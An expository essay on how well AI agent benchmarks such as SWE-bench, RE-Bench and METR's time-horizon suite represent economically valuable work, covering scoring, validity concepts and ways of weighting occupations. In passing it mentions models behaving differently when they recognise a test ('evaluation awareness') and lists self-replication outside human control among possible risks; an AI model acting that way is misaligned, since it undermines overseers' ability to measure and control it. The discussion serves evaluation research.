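# How far software and machine-learning benchmarks for AI agents represent economically valuable work

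## What agent benchmarks measure

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps with tools such as a terminal, a browser or a code editor. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare agents with one another and often with people. Most of the best-known benchmarks draw their tasks from software engineering and machine-learning research, but people use the scores to judge more broadly how much human work AI can do and how dangerous it could become.

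A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, engineers wrap it in a scaffold, software that passes the model's commands to tools and returns the results. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple one. The model writes a single command, the scaffold runs it and returns the command's output, and the loop repeats until the model submits an answer or uses up its budget. In a more elaborate scaffold, the model drafts a plan, proposes six commands and rates each of them, and the scaffold runs the highest-rated one.

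A benchmark score measures a model and its scaffold together, so a poor scaffold can make the model look less capable than it is. Kwa and colleagues report that careful tuning can make a very large difference. But when METR, the non-profit evaluation group behind that paper, tried the commercial coding tools Claude Code and Codex on its tasks, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 did no better in them than in METR's default scaffolds (METR 2026).

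Each task comes with instructions, some starting material such as code or data, and usually an automatic scorer, a program that examines the result of the agent's work and returns a score, often just pass or fail. Many benchmarks also have a human baseline, which records how long people take or how well they do on the same task. Without one, a reader who sees a score of 40% knows only that the agent failed more than half of the tasks the designers chose.

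### From a bug report to a hidden test

SWE-bench, a widely used software benchmark, takes its tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. Users of a project file "issues", which are bug reports or requests for features. A programmer answers with a "pull request", a proposed change to the code, and the project's maintainers merge it if they approve. To build *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that also changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

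One benchmark task comes from astropy, a Python library for astronomers. A user reports that astropy crashes on data files in a format called QDP if the commands in the file are in lower case, although the QDP program itself ignores case. The report includes a two-line example file and the error message it produces. The model receives this text and the code from before the fix, and has to produce a patch, a file listing the lines to remove and add. The scorer applies the patch and runs nine tests that the model never sees. One test failed before the real fix and checks whether the bug is gone. The other eight already passed and must still pass, so a patch that fixes the bug but breaks any of them gets no credit.

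Claude 2 failed this task. It was the strongest model in the 2023 paper, solving 1.96% of tasks in the main test. Its patch changed the capitals in the pattern that recognises commands to lower case, so the pattern matched "read" but no longer matched "READ". The patch failed the new test and some of the old ones. The maintainers' fix makes the pattern ignore case. It also accepts a lower-case "no" as the marker for a missing value, which the issue text does not mention.

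SWE-bench's tests measure only how the code behaves. On a task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude 2 passed every test by writing its own conversion function, whereas the maintainers used an option the library already offered. Jimenez and colleagues thought the model's version was clumsier and inconsistent with the rest of the code, but the task still counts as solved. Some issues were also too vague to act on and some tests too specific, so OpenAI and the SWE-bench team released a cleaned-up subset, SWE-bench Verified, in 2024 (*Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver*, 2024).

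### A research task with no right answer

RE-Bench is METR's set of machine-learning research tasks. Its original seven are open-ended, so the agent tries to get the best result it can in the time allowed. One of them, the scaling law experiment, is based on a choice every language-model developer faces. With a fixed amount of computing, a developer can train a wider model for fewer steps or a narrower one for more. The agent has to find the best trade-off for a budget of 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> arithmetic operations, but each of its trial runs must stay below 10<sup>16</sup>, a fiftieth of that. The natural approach is to train many small models, measure how their prediction error (the "loss") changes with width and training time, and extrapolate. The agent then submits a width, a number of steps and a forecast of the loss. The scorer adds the loss these settings reach on unseen web text to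 the error in the forecast, and a lower total is better.

A total like this means little without human scores on the same tasks. METR gave human experts eight hours per task and told them to score as well as they could. It counts an agent's attempt as a success if the agent matches the average score of the experts who worked for seven to nine hours. By that standard, OpenAI's o3 succeeded in 40% of its RE-Bench attempts and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 4%, according to Kwa and colleagues. The experts could use AI tools, so the standard may be somewhat higher than it would have been with unaided people.

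### METR's task suite

RE-Bench supplies the longer tasks in a larger suite that METR uses for its best-known measurements. Most of the other tasks come from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), which covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. METR added very short tasks, called SWAA (software atomic actions), to measure early models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, which fail nearly all longer tasks. The 2025 suite had 170 tasks.

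| Source | Tasks in 2025 | Human time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Work out from examples how one data format maps to another, and write a script that converts it (56 minutes) |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours each | The scaling law experiment |
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Choose which of four files most likely contains a password |

METR calls the people who set the human times baseliners. They are mostly contractors with a professional background in software, machine learning or cybersecurity. They average about five years of relevant experience, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They work in the same computing environment as the agents. METR records their screens to prevent cheating and pays bonuses for finishing and for being faster than the others. For the SWAA tasks, where a few seconds of overhead would heavily distort the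 result, METR timed its own staff in a custom web application.

METR calculates a task's duration as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. It excludes failures, partly because many people failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. The pay scheme gave contractors a reason to give up early and move on to something easier. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that excluding failures probably makes the long tasks look shorter than they are. The estimates also err in the other direction, because contractors start each task without knowing the project. METR says on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that a professional who already knew the project would probably be quicker.

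Researchers had no measured human times for 21 tasks in the original suite, so they estimated them. This problem has grown in the version METR released in January 2026, which has 228 tasks. Of these, 31 take eight hours or more, and *Time Horizon 1.1* gives measured human times for only five of those 31.

### The time horizon

METR condenses an agent's results on all these tasks into one number. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent is predicted to succeed with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. To find it, METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's successes and failures:

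P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log<sub>2</sub> h − log<sub>2</sub> t)))

Here t is the human time for the task and h is the agent's 50% horizon. If t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, whatever the value of b. The number b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, each doubling of the task's length counts as an equal step. School testing uses a curve of the same shape to relate a pupil's ability to the difficulty of a question. METR takes difficulty from the human times, whereas testers normally infer it from the pupils' answers.

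Suppose a hypothetical agent has a 50% horizon of 2 hours and b = 0.6. An 8-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the exponent is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and the probability of success is 1 / (1 + e<sup>1.2</sup>), or about 23%. The 80% horizon can be found by solving the same formula for t. A probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so b(log<sub>2</sub> h − log<sub>2</sub> t) must equal ln 4, about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 puts t about 2.3 doublings below 2 hours, or about 24 minutes. An agent that completes two-hour tasks half the time therefore reaches even 80% reliability only on tasks shorter than half an hour. The gap is similar for real agents, whose 80% horizons Kwa and colleagues found to be four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

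GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% therefore reflects the mix of tasks at least as much as the agent's chance of success on any single task. The fitted curve also assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount each time human time doubles, which is only roughly right. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the data with a more flexible curve and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

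METR's main finding is that the 50% horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, although the exact rate depends on which tasks are included. This trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to account for uncertainty in the human times. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The reanalysis did not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also bias the doubling time.

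Time-horizon estimates for recent models are very imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours because the suite has few tasks hard enough for the model to fail. By May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks.

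### Misreadings of the time horizon

METR says the hours in an agent's time horizon measure how hard tasks are, based on how long they take people, not how long the agent can work by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may well finish a task that takes a person two hours in a fraction of that time.

A two-hour horizon applies to tasks like those in the suite, which are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It does not mean that an agent can do any intellectual work that takes a person two hours. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

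METR also rejects treating an eight-hour horizon as a working day, and so as a job that AI can take over. One reason is that most jobs lie outside software. The human times are also closer to those of a new hire or a freelancer than to those of an employee who knows the project. Most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score, and agents did worse on the messier tasks even within METR's suite. In a later note for METR, one of the time-horizon paper's main authors points out that some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. Measuring a horizon at 99% reliability would take around 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, more than the whole suite contains.

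### From scores to usefulness and risk

Despite these cautions, people draw large conclusions from benchmark scores, and they have good reasons to want to. Some infer economic usefulness from the scores. Kwa and colleagues do this guardedly. They extend their trend to a horizon of one working month (167 hours), which it reaches between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If the results carry over to real software work, they argue, AI could by then automate many software tasks that now take a person a month.

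People also use benchmark scores to infer risk. The same paper lists the autonomous development of weapons and self-replication outside human control among the things a sufficiently capable AI could do. Many frontier developers have committed to choosing their safeguards based on measured capabilities, so a score that misses a dangerous ability, or suggests one that is absent, could lead them to choose the wrong safeguards.

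Both inferences depend on the benchmark representing some other set of tasks. Kwa and colleagues describe their suite as "heavily skewed toward software engineering and ML research". They see reasons to think it differs systematically from economically valuable work, and perhaps also from the tasks that matter for risk.

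## What external validity means

External validity is the degree to which a result found on one set of tasks, people and settings holds for others. The term comes from research on teaching and psychology. In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (1963), Campbell and Stanley distinguished internal validity, which concerns whether the treatment made a difference in the experiment at hand, from external validity, which concerns the other populations, settings, treatments and measurements to which the effect extends. They called internal validity the minimum needed to interpret an experiment, and thought the question of external validity could never be completely settled.

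Cook and Campbell expanded this scheme to four kinds of validity in 1979. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, kept the four and widened two of the definitions. They treat a failure of external validity as an interaction, meaning that the size or direction of an effect depends on the participants, the setting or the way researchers measured it. One of their examples is a US job-training programme for adults with intellectual disabilities. It raised employment and earnings overall, but participants with an IQ below 40 gained little or nothing. None of the 12 sites was in the South, and only 5% of the people invited volunteered, so the experiment could not show how well the programme would work in the South or with less willing people.

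### The parts of an agent evaluation

Shadish and colleagues follow the psychologist Lee Cronbach in dividing an experiment into units, treatments, observations and settings. In a school experiment, these might be the pupils, a teaching method, an exam and the school. In an agent evaluation, the units are the tasks, because the evaluator applies the agent to each task much as a teacher applies a method to each pupil.

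| Part of an experiment | In an agent evaluation | A change that could alter the result |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Tasks | From bugs in public Python libraries to bugs in a bank's private code |
| Treatment | Model with its scaffold | From a research scaffold to a commercial coding tool |
| Observations | Scoring rule | From passing hidden tests to satisfying the project's maintainers |
| Settings | Working conditions, such as time limits, tools and access to other people | From a sealed test computer to a live website |

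Benchmark scores depend partly on working conditions, which are easy to overlook. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) notes that most scaffolds stop an agent after a set time or number of steps. If most failures come from runs that hit this limit, a slightly more efficient agent can score much higher. On web-browsing benchmarks, pop-ups and CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep out bots) can stop every agent in the same way. The score does not show this, so evaluators have to read the logs to find out how the agents might do without these barriers.

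Cronbach also distinguished the cases a study includes, the domain the researchers meant to study, and cases outside that domain. For SWE-bench, the domain might be all resolved issues in popular open-source Python projects, which would exclude repairing a bank's payment software. Cronbach thought most questions about external validity concern cases outside the study, because people raise them only after the study is over. A manager raises such a question when they read an agent's benchmark score and wonder whether to buy the agent.

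The original definition of external validity covers causal effects, whereas a benchmark score alone is a success rate. A comparison of two models with the same scaffold on the same tasks is closer to an experiment. People who evaluate AI use the term for both scores and comparisons. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), for example, rates external validity by whether findings generalise to real-world use. Its criteria include test conditions that resemble deployment and prompts that neither inflate nor suppress a model's ability. It also expects evaluators to check whether a model behaves differently because it recognises a test ("evaluation awareness"). Campbell and Stanley listed the equivalent problem with human subjects in 1963 as "reactive effects of experimental arrangements".

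### One benchmark, several kinds of failure

SWE-bench Verified, the cleaned-up set of 500 SWE-bench tasks, helps distinguish the kinds of validity. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, published in 2026, describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently. At least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected working fixes. The models OpenAI tested could also reproduce original human-written fixes, which suggests that answers had leaked into their training data.

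Suppose a developer tries a new training method, and the resulting model scores 70% when its predecessor scored 50%. If the new model was also trained on more of the leaked fixes, the leak could explain the whole rise, and the comparison would lack internal validity as evidence for the method. Faulty tests do less harm here because both models take the same tests, but they favour a model that has memorised the original fix. The maintainers' fix for the astropy bug accepts a lower-case "no", which is not mentioned in the bug report. If a test required this, a model that reproduced the original patch would pass, while one that solved the problem as described would fail.

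Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability it is said to measure. Leaked answers weaken it by inflating scores, which then partly measure memory, and tests that reject working fixes weaken it by making a model look worse than it is. A score can also be described as measuring a broader ability than the test covers. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) counts content validity, the extent to which a test covers a whole ability rather than an easily measured part, as evidence for construct validity. Even with perfect tests and no leaked answers, a score for fixing Python bugs would be an incomplete measure of "software engineering", which also includes design, code review and deciding what to build.

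An evaluator could fix all these problems and rename the score "fixing well-described bugs in public Python libraries". The name would then be accurate, but the score might still be a poor guide to performance on private code or in accounting. This is a question of external validity. Shadish and colleagues stress that a researcher can describe everything in a study correctly and still be wrong about where the result holds. If a benchmark's solutions have leaked into a model's training data, the inflated score may carry over quite well to other well-known bugs whose fixes the model has memorised, but badly to unpublished code.

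Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts some later outcome, such as the share of an agent's patches that a company accepts. A benchmark can keep its predictive validity despite serious flaws. If leaked fixes in the training data added ten points to every model's score, the benchmark would predict which model does best at work just as well as before. But the correlation can break down if developers change their practices, for instance if one removes the leaked fixes from its training data and the others do not.

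Most researchers now use "ecological validity" to mean an experiment's resemblance to real life. *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) traces the term to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who used it much more narrowly, for the correlation between a perceptible cue and the thing in the world that it indicates. SWE-bench Verified does well in the modern sense because its tasks come from real users of real software, but that didn't prevent the leak or the faulty tests. Holleman and colleagues would rather researchers name the particular context they care about than call an experiment "ecologically valid".

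Brunswik's narrower meaning is still useful for evaluating agents. An error message, for example, is a cue to where a bug is. If error messages point to the bug more reliably in benchmark tasks than in everyday projects, an agent that trusts them will do worse in everyday work. *Ecological Validity and “Ecological Validity”* defends both meanings with a similar argument, that the validity of an experiment's cues determines whether the experiment as a whole resembles the outside world.

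Brunswik's remedy was representative design, which he considered the only method for studying the more complex achievements of perception (Brunswik, 1956). Its rule, as Hammond sums it up in *Representative Design* (1998), is that researchers may generalise only to the circumstances or objects they have sampled. Not every evaluation needs to meet this standard. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes a construct-oriented approach, in which designers control for confounding factors and often adapt tasks from cognitive science. Such tests may not represent real-world performance well, but that is not their main purpose.

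### Carrying a result over by reweighting

A list of threats to external validity helps a critic find fault with a generalisation, but it does not establish when one is justified. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that the earlier literature consisted mostly of threats. They argue that researchers look prudent when they cite threats but invite criticism when they state their assumptions. Pearl and Bareinboim set out to find the assumptions that would justify applying a result from one population to another, which they call transport.

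Their simplest example is a trial in Los Angeles that estimates the effect of a treatment for each age group. New York's population is older. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, the overall effect in New York is the average of the age-specific effects, weighted by the ages of New Yorkers. Demographers have long used a similar calculation, known as standardisation. Pearl and Bareinboim write mainly about causal effects but note that the approach can also help to transfer ordinary statistical findings. For an agent's success rate, it becomes:

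success in the target = sum over task types of (success on that type) × (weight of that type in the target)

The target population, or target, is the full set of tasks that someone wants to draw a conclusion about. A task weight is the share of that population that a type of task makes up, measured by number of tasks, hours, wages or something else.

Suppose 90% of a benchmark's tasks are clean, with clear goals and all the necessary information, and 10% are messy. An agent that solves 80% of the clean tasks and 30% of the messy ones scores 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75%. If a company's work is 30% clean and 70% messy, the same agent would solve 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 30% = 45% of it. The 30-point drop comes entirely from the mix of tasks, because the agent's success rate on each type is unchanged.

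This calculation works only if someone has measured the features that affect success. Suppose every task in the benchmark and at the company takes a person one hour, and the evaluators recorded only length. Reweighting by length would still give 75%, because it cannot separate the clean tasks from the messy ones. Pearl and Bareinboim discuss a similar case in which age determines how people respond to a treatment, but researchers record people's language proficiency and not their age. If New Yorkers learn the language younger, a New Yorker and an Angeleno with equal proficiency will tend to differ in age, and so in their response.

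Adjusting for the wrong feature can make an estimate worse. If the two cities have the same mix of ages and differ only in how early people learn the language, the Los Angeles average applies to New York unchanged, and reweighting by language skill would distort it. The recorded data cannot distinguish this case from one in which the ages differ, so someone has to know what causes the difference in language skill. Similarly, an evaluator of agents has to know why they fail as well as which tasks they fail. If a target has more Java than the benchmark, the evaluator should adjust for it only if the programming language, or something associated with it, affects success.

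The agent's success rate on each type of task must also be the same in both settings. A messy benchmark task might lack one piece of information, while a messy task at the company might involve three departments that disagree about the goal. If the agent solves only 10% of the company's messy tasks, its overall success rate falls from 45% to 31%. The estimate can also be too low if the company lets the agent ask questions that the benchmark does not allow. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a similar example from testing predictive models, where weighting by user attributes can correct for a change in the kinds of users but not for a change in how active otherwise similar users are.

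The last premise, overlap, is that every kind of task in the target population also occurs in the benchmark. Suppose the company's work is 24% clean, 56% messy and 20% negotiation with suppliers, which the benchmark never tests. The clean and messy tasks contribute 0.24 × 80% + 0.56 × 30% = 36 percentage points. Negotiation could add anything from 0 to 20 points, so the agent's overall success rate could be anywhere from 36% to 56%. Dropping the negotiation tasks and rescaling the rest gives 45% again, but using that figure for the whole company assumes, without evidence, that the agent would also succeed in 45% of negotiations.

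### Why more runs do not help

Evaluators can run an agent many times on each task to reduce the effect of chance variation between runs. In the example, this would make the 75% estimate more precise but bring it no closer to the company's 45%. It also would not narrow the range of 36% to 56%, because repeating coding tasks provides no evidence about how well the agent negotiates with suppliers.

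Extra runs may not help much even with the types of task that the benchmark does contain. Suppose it has 90 clean tasks and 10 messy ones, and the agent solves the same 72 clean and 3 messy tasks on every run. More runs would add no information. Even if the 10 messy tasks are a random sample of messy work, the standard error of the 30% success rate is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 10), or about 14 percentage points. Messy tasks make up only a tenth of the benchmark average, so its standard error is about 4 points. For the company with 70% messy work, the standard error is about 10 points, because the estimate depends mostly on those 10 tasks. The evaluator needs new messy tasks to reduce this error.

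Brunswik criticised psychologists for a similar imbalance, which he called a "double standard". They sampled people carefully but gave little thought to how they sampled situations. Hammond recalls a prominent study of how an examiner affects people's responses that tested many people but used only two examiners. Campbell and Stanley described a related "error of misplaced precision" in studies that collect elaborate detail on a single group and have nothing to compare it with. They recommended halving the observations and putting the effort saved into a suitable comparison.

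In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST published a set of statistical methods for AI benchmarks. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, the methods distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across a broader population of similar questions. Using simulations and the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks, NIST showed how a regression model can estimate generalized accuracy and its uncertainty. The estimate applies to new questions of the same kinds, but not to kinds of work that the benchmark leaves out.

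### Rankings, levels and trends

A result may carry over in part. Shadish and colleagues distinguish between an effect that keeps the same size elsewhere and one that keeps only the same direction. They usually prefer to ask about direction, because in many reviews of experiments the direction is similar across studies while the size varies considerably. For agents, size corresponds to a level, such as a 75% success rate, and direction corresponds to a ranking, such as agent B being better than agent A.

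| Agent | Clean tasks | Messy tasks | Benchmark (90% clean) | Company (30% clean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% | 56% | 32% |
| B | 80% | 30% | 75% | 45% |
| C | 85% | 15% | 78% | 36% |

In this extension of the example, B beats A on both types of task, so it beats A in any mix. We can recommend B over A without knowing the weights, which affect only the size of B's lead. C is slightly better than B on clean tasks but much worse on messy ones, so it comes first on the benchmark but does worse than B at the company. A ranking carries over safely when one agent is better at every type of task that matters, but you can't tell from the overall scores whether it is.

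Rankings can also hold when a benchmark omits some of the work. If 20% of the company's work is negotiation, the remaining 80% contributes 10.4 percentage points to B's overall lead over A. A could overtake B only if its success rate in negotiations were more than 52 points higher. That is possible but would be unusual, whereas B's overall success rate is still uncertain by 20 points.

Inferring trends in real work from trends in benchmark scores needs a separate justification. Suppose the next version of B solves 90% of clean tasks but still only 30% of messy ones. Its benchmark score rises from 75% to 84%, but its success rate at the company rises only from 45% to 48%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that frontier models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with longer and more realistic coding tasks than SWE-bench Verified, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.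 This shows rapid progress on the benchmark's 731 public tasks, but companies would see the same rise only if the agents had improved as much on the kinds of work those tasks leave out.

A trend can also carry over when the level does not. Suppose the time horizon for some other kind of work is always a tenth of the horizon for software, and the software horizon doubles every seven months, as in METR's original trend. The other horizon then also doubles every seven months, but lags by about 23 months (log<sub>2</sub> 10, or about 3.3 doublings). If the other horizon doubled only every 14 months, the lag would keep growing, and forecasts based on the software trend would be too early by a growing margin. Predicting when agents will reach a particular horizon in another field therefore requires evidence about both the current horizon in that field and its rate of growth.

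## What counts as economically valuable work

Work is economically valuable if someone pays for it or would be willing to. This definition covers software development, nursing, hairdressing and thousands of other activities, but it does not specify how much each should count. Whether a benchmark is "representative of the economy" therefore depends on the weights chosen for different tasks.

Suppose an imaginary economy consists entirely of software, law and management. An agent succeeds at 80% of the software tasks, 50% of the legal tasks and 30% of the management tasks. Three invented sets of weights give three overall success rates:

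| Weighting | Software | Law | Management | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People employed | 20% | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Wage bill | 30% | 15% | 55% | 48% |
| Current AI use | 70% | 20% | 10% | 69% |

Each overall figure is a weighted average, as in the earlier example of clean and messy tasks. The wage-bill figure is higher than the employment figure because programmers and lawyers in this economy earn almost twice as much as managers. The usage figure is higher still because people there mostly use AI for software.

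### Ways to weight work

| Weighting | How much a kind of work counts | A question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Number of people who do it | How many people do work that agents can do? |
| Wage bill | Number of people × their pay | How much of employers' spending on labour goes to such work? |
| Contribution to GDP | Value the industry adds, including profits and rents | Which industries matter most for total output? |
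| Freelance prices | What clients paid for finished projects | How much could an agent earn by selling finished work? |
| AI usage | Share of AI conversations or computing | How well do agents do what people now ask of them? |
| Extra value of a better model | Gain from using the best model instead of a cheaper one | Which new model is worth paying for? |

Employment and the wage bill are the easiest measures to calculate, because the US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes head counts and pay for each occupation. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) use both in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, multiplying an occupation's employment by its median salary to get what they call its "capital". Even head counts depend on the method. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues put computer and mathematical occupations at 7.6% of US employment, while Anthropic (2026), in its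 June Economic Index report, gives 4%. Both use the bureau's data, so they probably divided by different totals.

A sector's share of GDP can differ sharply from its share of pay. OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), covers nine sectors of the US economy. The largest is real estate and rental, with 13.8% of GDP, while professional, scientific and technical services contribute 8.1%. The paper also lists the total pay of the main digital occupations it assigns to each sector. The five in professional services earn about $741 billion a year, twelve times the $62 billion earned by the five in real estate. Much of real estate's contribution to GDP is rent on buildings, including the rent that national accountants treat homeowners as paying to themselves, and an agent can't produce that rent by doing office work well.

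GDPval combines several ways of weighting work. Patwardhan and colleagues chose sectors that contribute more than 5% of GDP, then selected the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages in each sector. They valued each task by multiplying the hours it takes by the median wage. But the public set has five tasks for each of its 44 occupations, so a plain average gives concierges, who earn $1.8 billion a year in total, the same weight as general and operations managers, who earn $477 billion. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which estimates how much economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy, weights occupations by their sector's share of GDP and their share of employment within the sector. It uses wages only to put a dollar value on each task, so that high pay does not count twice.

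A freelance price is what a client paid for a usable result. If an agent completes ten logos priced at $50 each but fails at an animation priced at $1,500, it has finished 91% of the projects but earned only 25% of the money. Benchmarks of freelance projects, such as the Remote Labor Index, make it possible to weight results by price in this way. But such prices exist only for work that clients buy in pieces, which excludes work such as the individual decisions of a hospital ward manager.

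Usage data show what work people give to AI. Computer and mathematical work makes up roughly 30% of the usage of Anthropic's Claude models, far above its share of employment. The share of each kind of work depends on whether one counts people, sessions or tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. In the survey that accompanies the June report, 23% of respondents worked in management, but management tasks accounted for 4% of sessions. Counting tokens would give more weight to better-paid work, since Anthropic found that a typical conversation about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as one from the worst-paid third.

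Usage weights also depend on the product. The ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of conversations on Claude's chat site between November 2025 and February 2026. The index's March report (Anthropic, 2026) attributes this partly to coding moving to Claude Code, which splits the work into smaller calls that the index labels as separate tasks. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) used WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and found AI use in at least three-quarters of tasks for only 0.4% of occupations, compared with 4% in an earlier study of Claude. Usage weights probably also overstate what agents can do, because people stop bringing them tasks at which they fail.

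Weighting fields by the extra value a better model would add can reverse their ranking by spending. Suppose companies spend $100 million a year on routine insurance letters and $10 million on chip design. A new model raises the share of letters handled correctly from 95% to 96%, and the success rate in chip design from 10% to 40%. If value is proportional to success, the improvement is worth $1 million in insurance letters and $3 million in chip design. Chip design therefore gets three times the weight of insurance letters, although companies spend a tenth as much on it. These weights are hard to estimate and change with every new model.

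### How O\*NET divides jobs into tasks

Employment and pay statistics are broken down by occupation but not by task. To find out what accountants or nurses do, researchers use O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of more than 900 occupations. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) counts 18,797 task statements in release 30.2. One of an accountant's tasks, for example, is to prepare adjusting journal entries. O\*NET also has a separate classification of work activities that many occupations share. Wang and colleagues use its broader levels, which group 41 activities, such as getting information and working with computers, under four headings: information input, mental processes, work output and interacting with others.

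Workers and occupational experts rate each task's importance (up to 5), frequency (up to 7) and relevance to the occupation (up to 100%). O\*NET now keeps a task on an occupation's list if its relevance is at least 25%, up from 10% before release 29.0. The change affected 466 task statements in 228 occupations, besides the 80 occupations that had new ratings, according to O\*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0*.

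Researchers then have to turn these ratings into weights. To decide which occupations are mostly digital, Patwardhan and colleagues divided each rating by its maximum and averaged the results. A task with an importance of 4, a frequency of 3.5 and a relevance of 90% would get (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.9) / 3, or about 0.73. *Working with AI* (2025), a study of which occupations generative AI can help with, makes the weight grow exponentially with importance, on the grounds that the five-point scale compresses very large differences.

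Neither method measures the time spent on each task. Someone who spends five minutes a day on one task and two full days a month on another does the first far more often but spends about nine times as long on the second. In the releases that Patwardhan and colleagues used, 32 occupations also had no task ratings, including software developers, the occupation that agent benchmarks test most.

The ratings also leave the standard of work unclear. The National Research Council's *A Database for a Changing Economy* (2010), a review of O\*NET, points out that people rating the abilities needed to perform a job must know whether "perform" means minimally acceptable or very good work. Evaluators of agents have the same problem when they decide what counts as success on a task.

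### What a list of tasks leaves out

The best-known use of O\*NET in AI research is a 2023 study by Eloundou and colleagues, which estimated how many of each occupation's tasks a language model could speed up. Eloundou and colleagues warned that their analysis "would largely be invalidated" if a list of tasks is not a valid picture of most work in an occupation. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), who quote this warning in *AI Exposure Scores*, think later users have often ignored it.

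One reason for doubt is that tasks depend on each other. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps. When AI performs several consecutive steps, a person needs to check only the final output. Suppose a job has five one-hour steps, AI can do three of them, and a check takes 20 minutes. If the three steps are consecutive, the worker needs two hours for the other steps plus one check, or 2 hours 20 minutes in total. If they are the first, third and fifth, the worker needs three checks, and the total rises to 3 hours. AI can do 60% of the steps in both cases.

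O\*NET does not record the order of tasks, so Demirer and colleagues had a language model generate it. They also used a separate catalogue of business processes whose order practitioners had documented. When AI could do a given share of steps, people used it for fewer steps if the ones it could do were more scattered. The evidence fits their model, although the O\*NET part depends on the generated order. They found that the results held up under different prompts, and that the method largely recovered the documented order of processes.

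Average success rates are also misleading when tasks depend on each other. Many jobs need every part done properly. Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the example of a drummer who is mostly on the beat. If a job has five essential steps and an agent succeeds at each 90% of the time, independently, its average success rate per step is 90%, but it completes the whole job only 59% of the time (0.9<sup>5</sup>).

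Coordination is even harder to identify in O\*NET, which rates the general importance of interacting with others but does not show in its task statements who has to wait for whom or who settles a disagreement. *When Coordination Is Avoidable* (2026) used a language model to infer from 13,417 task statements which tasks need coordination, but cautions against reading the labels as direct measures of what happens in practice. Lund and colleagues list tacit knowledge and trust as further omissions. They cite a study by Yin and colleagues that repeated the 2023 scoring with three newer models, which disagreed most about supervisory jobs and jobs that combine mental and physical work.

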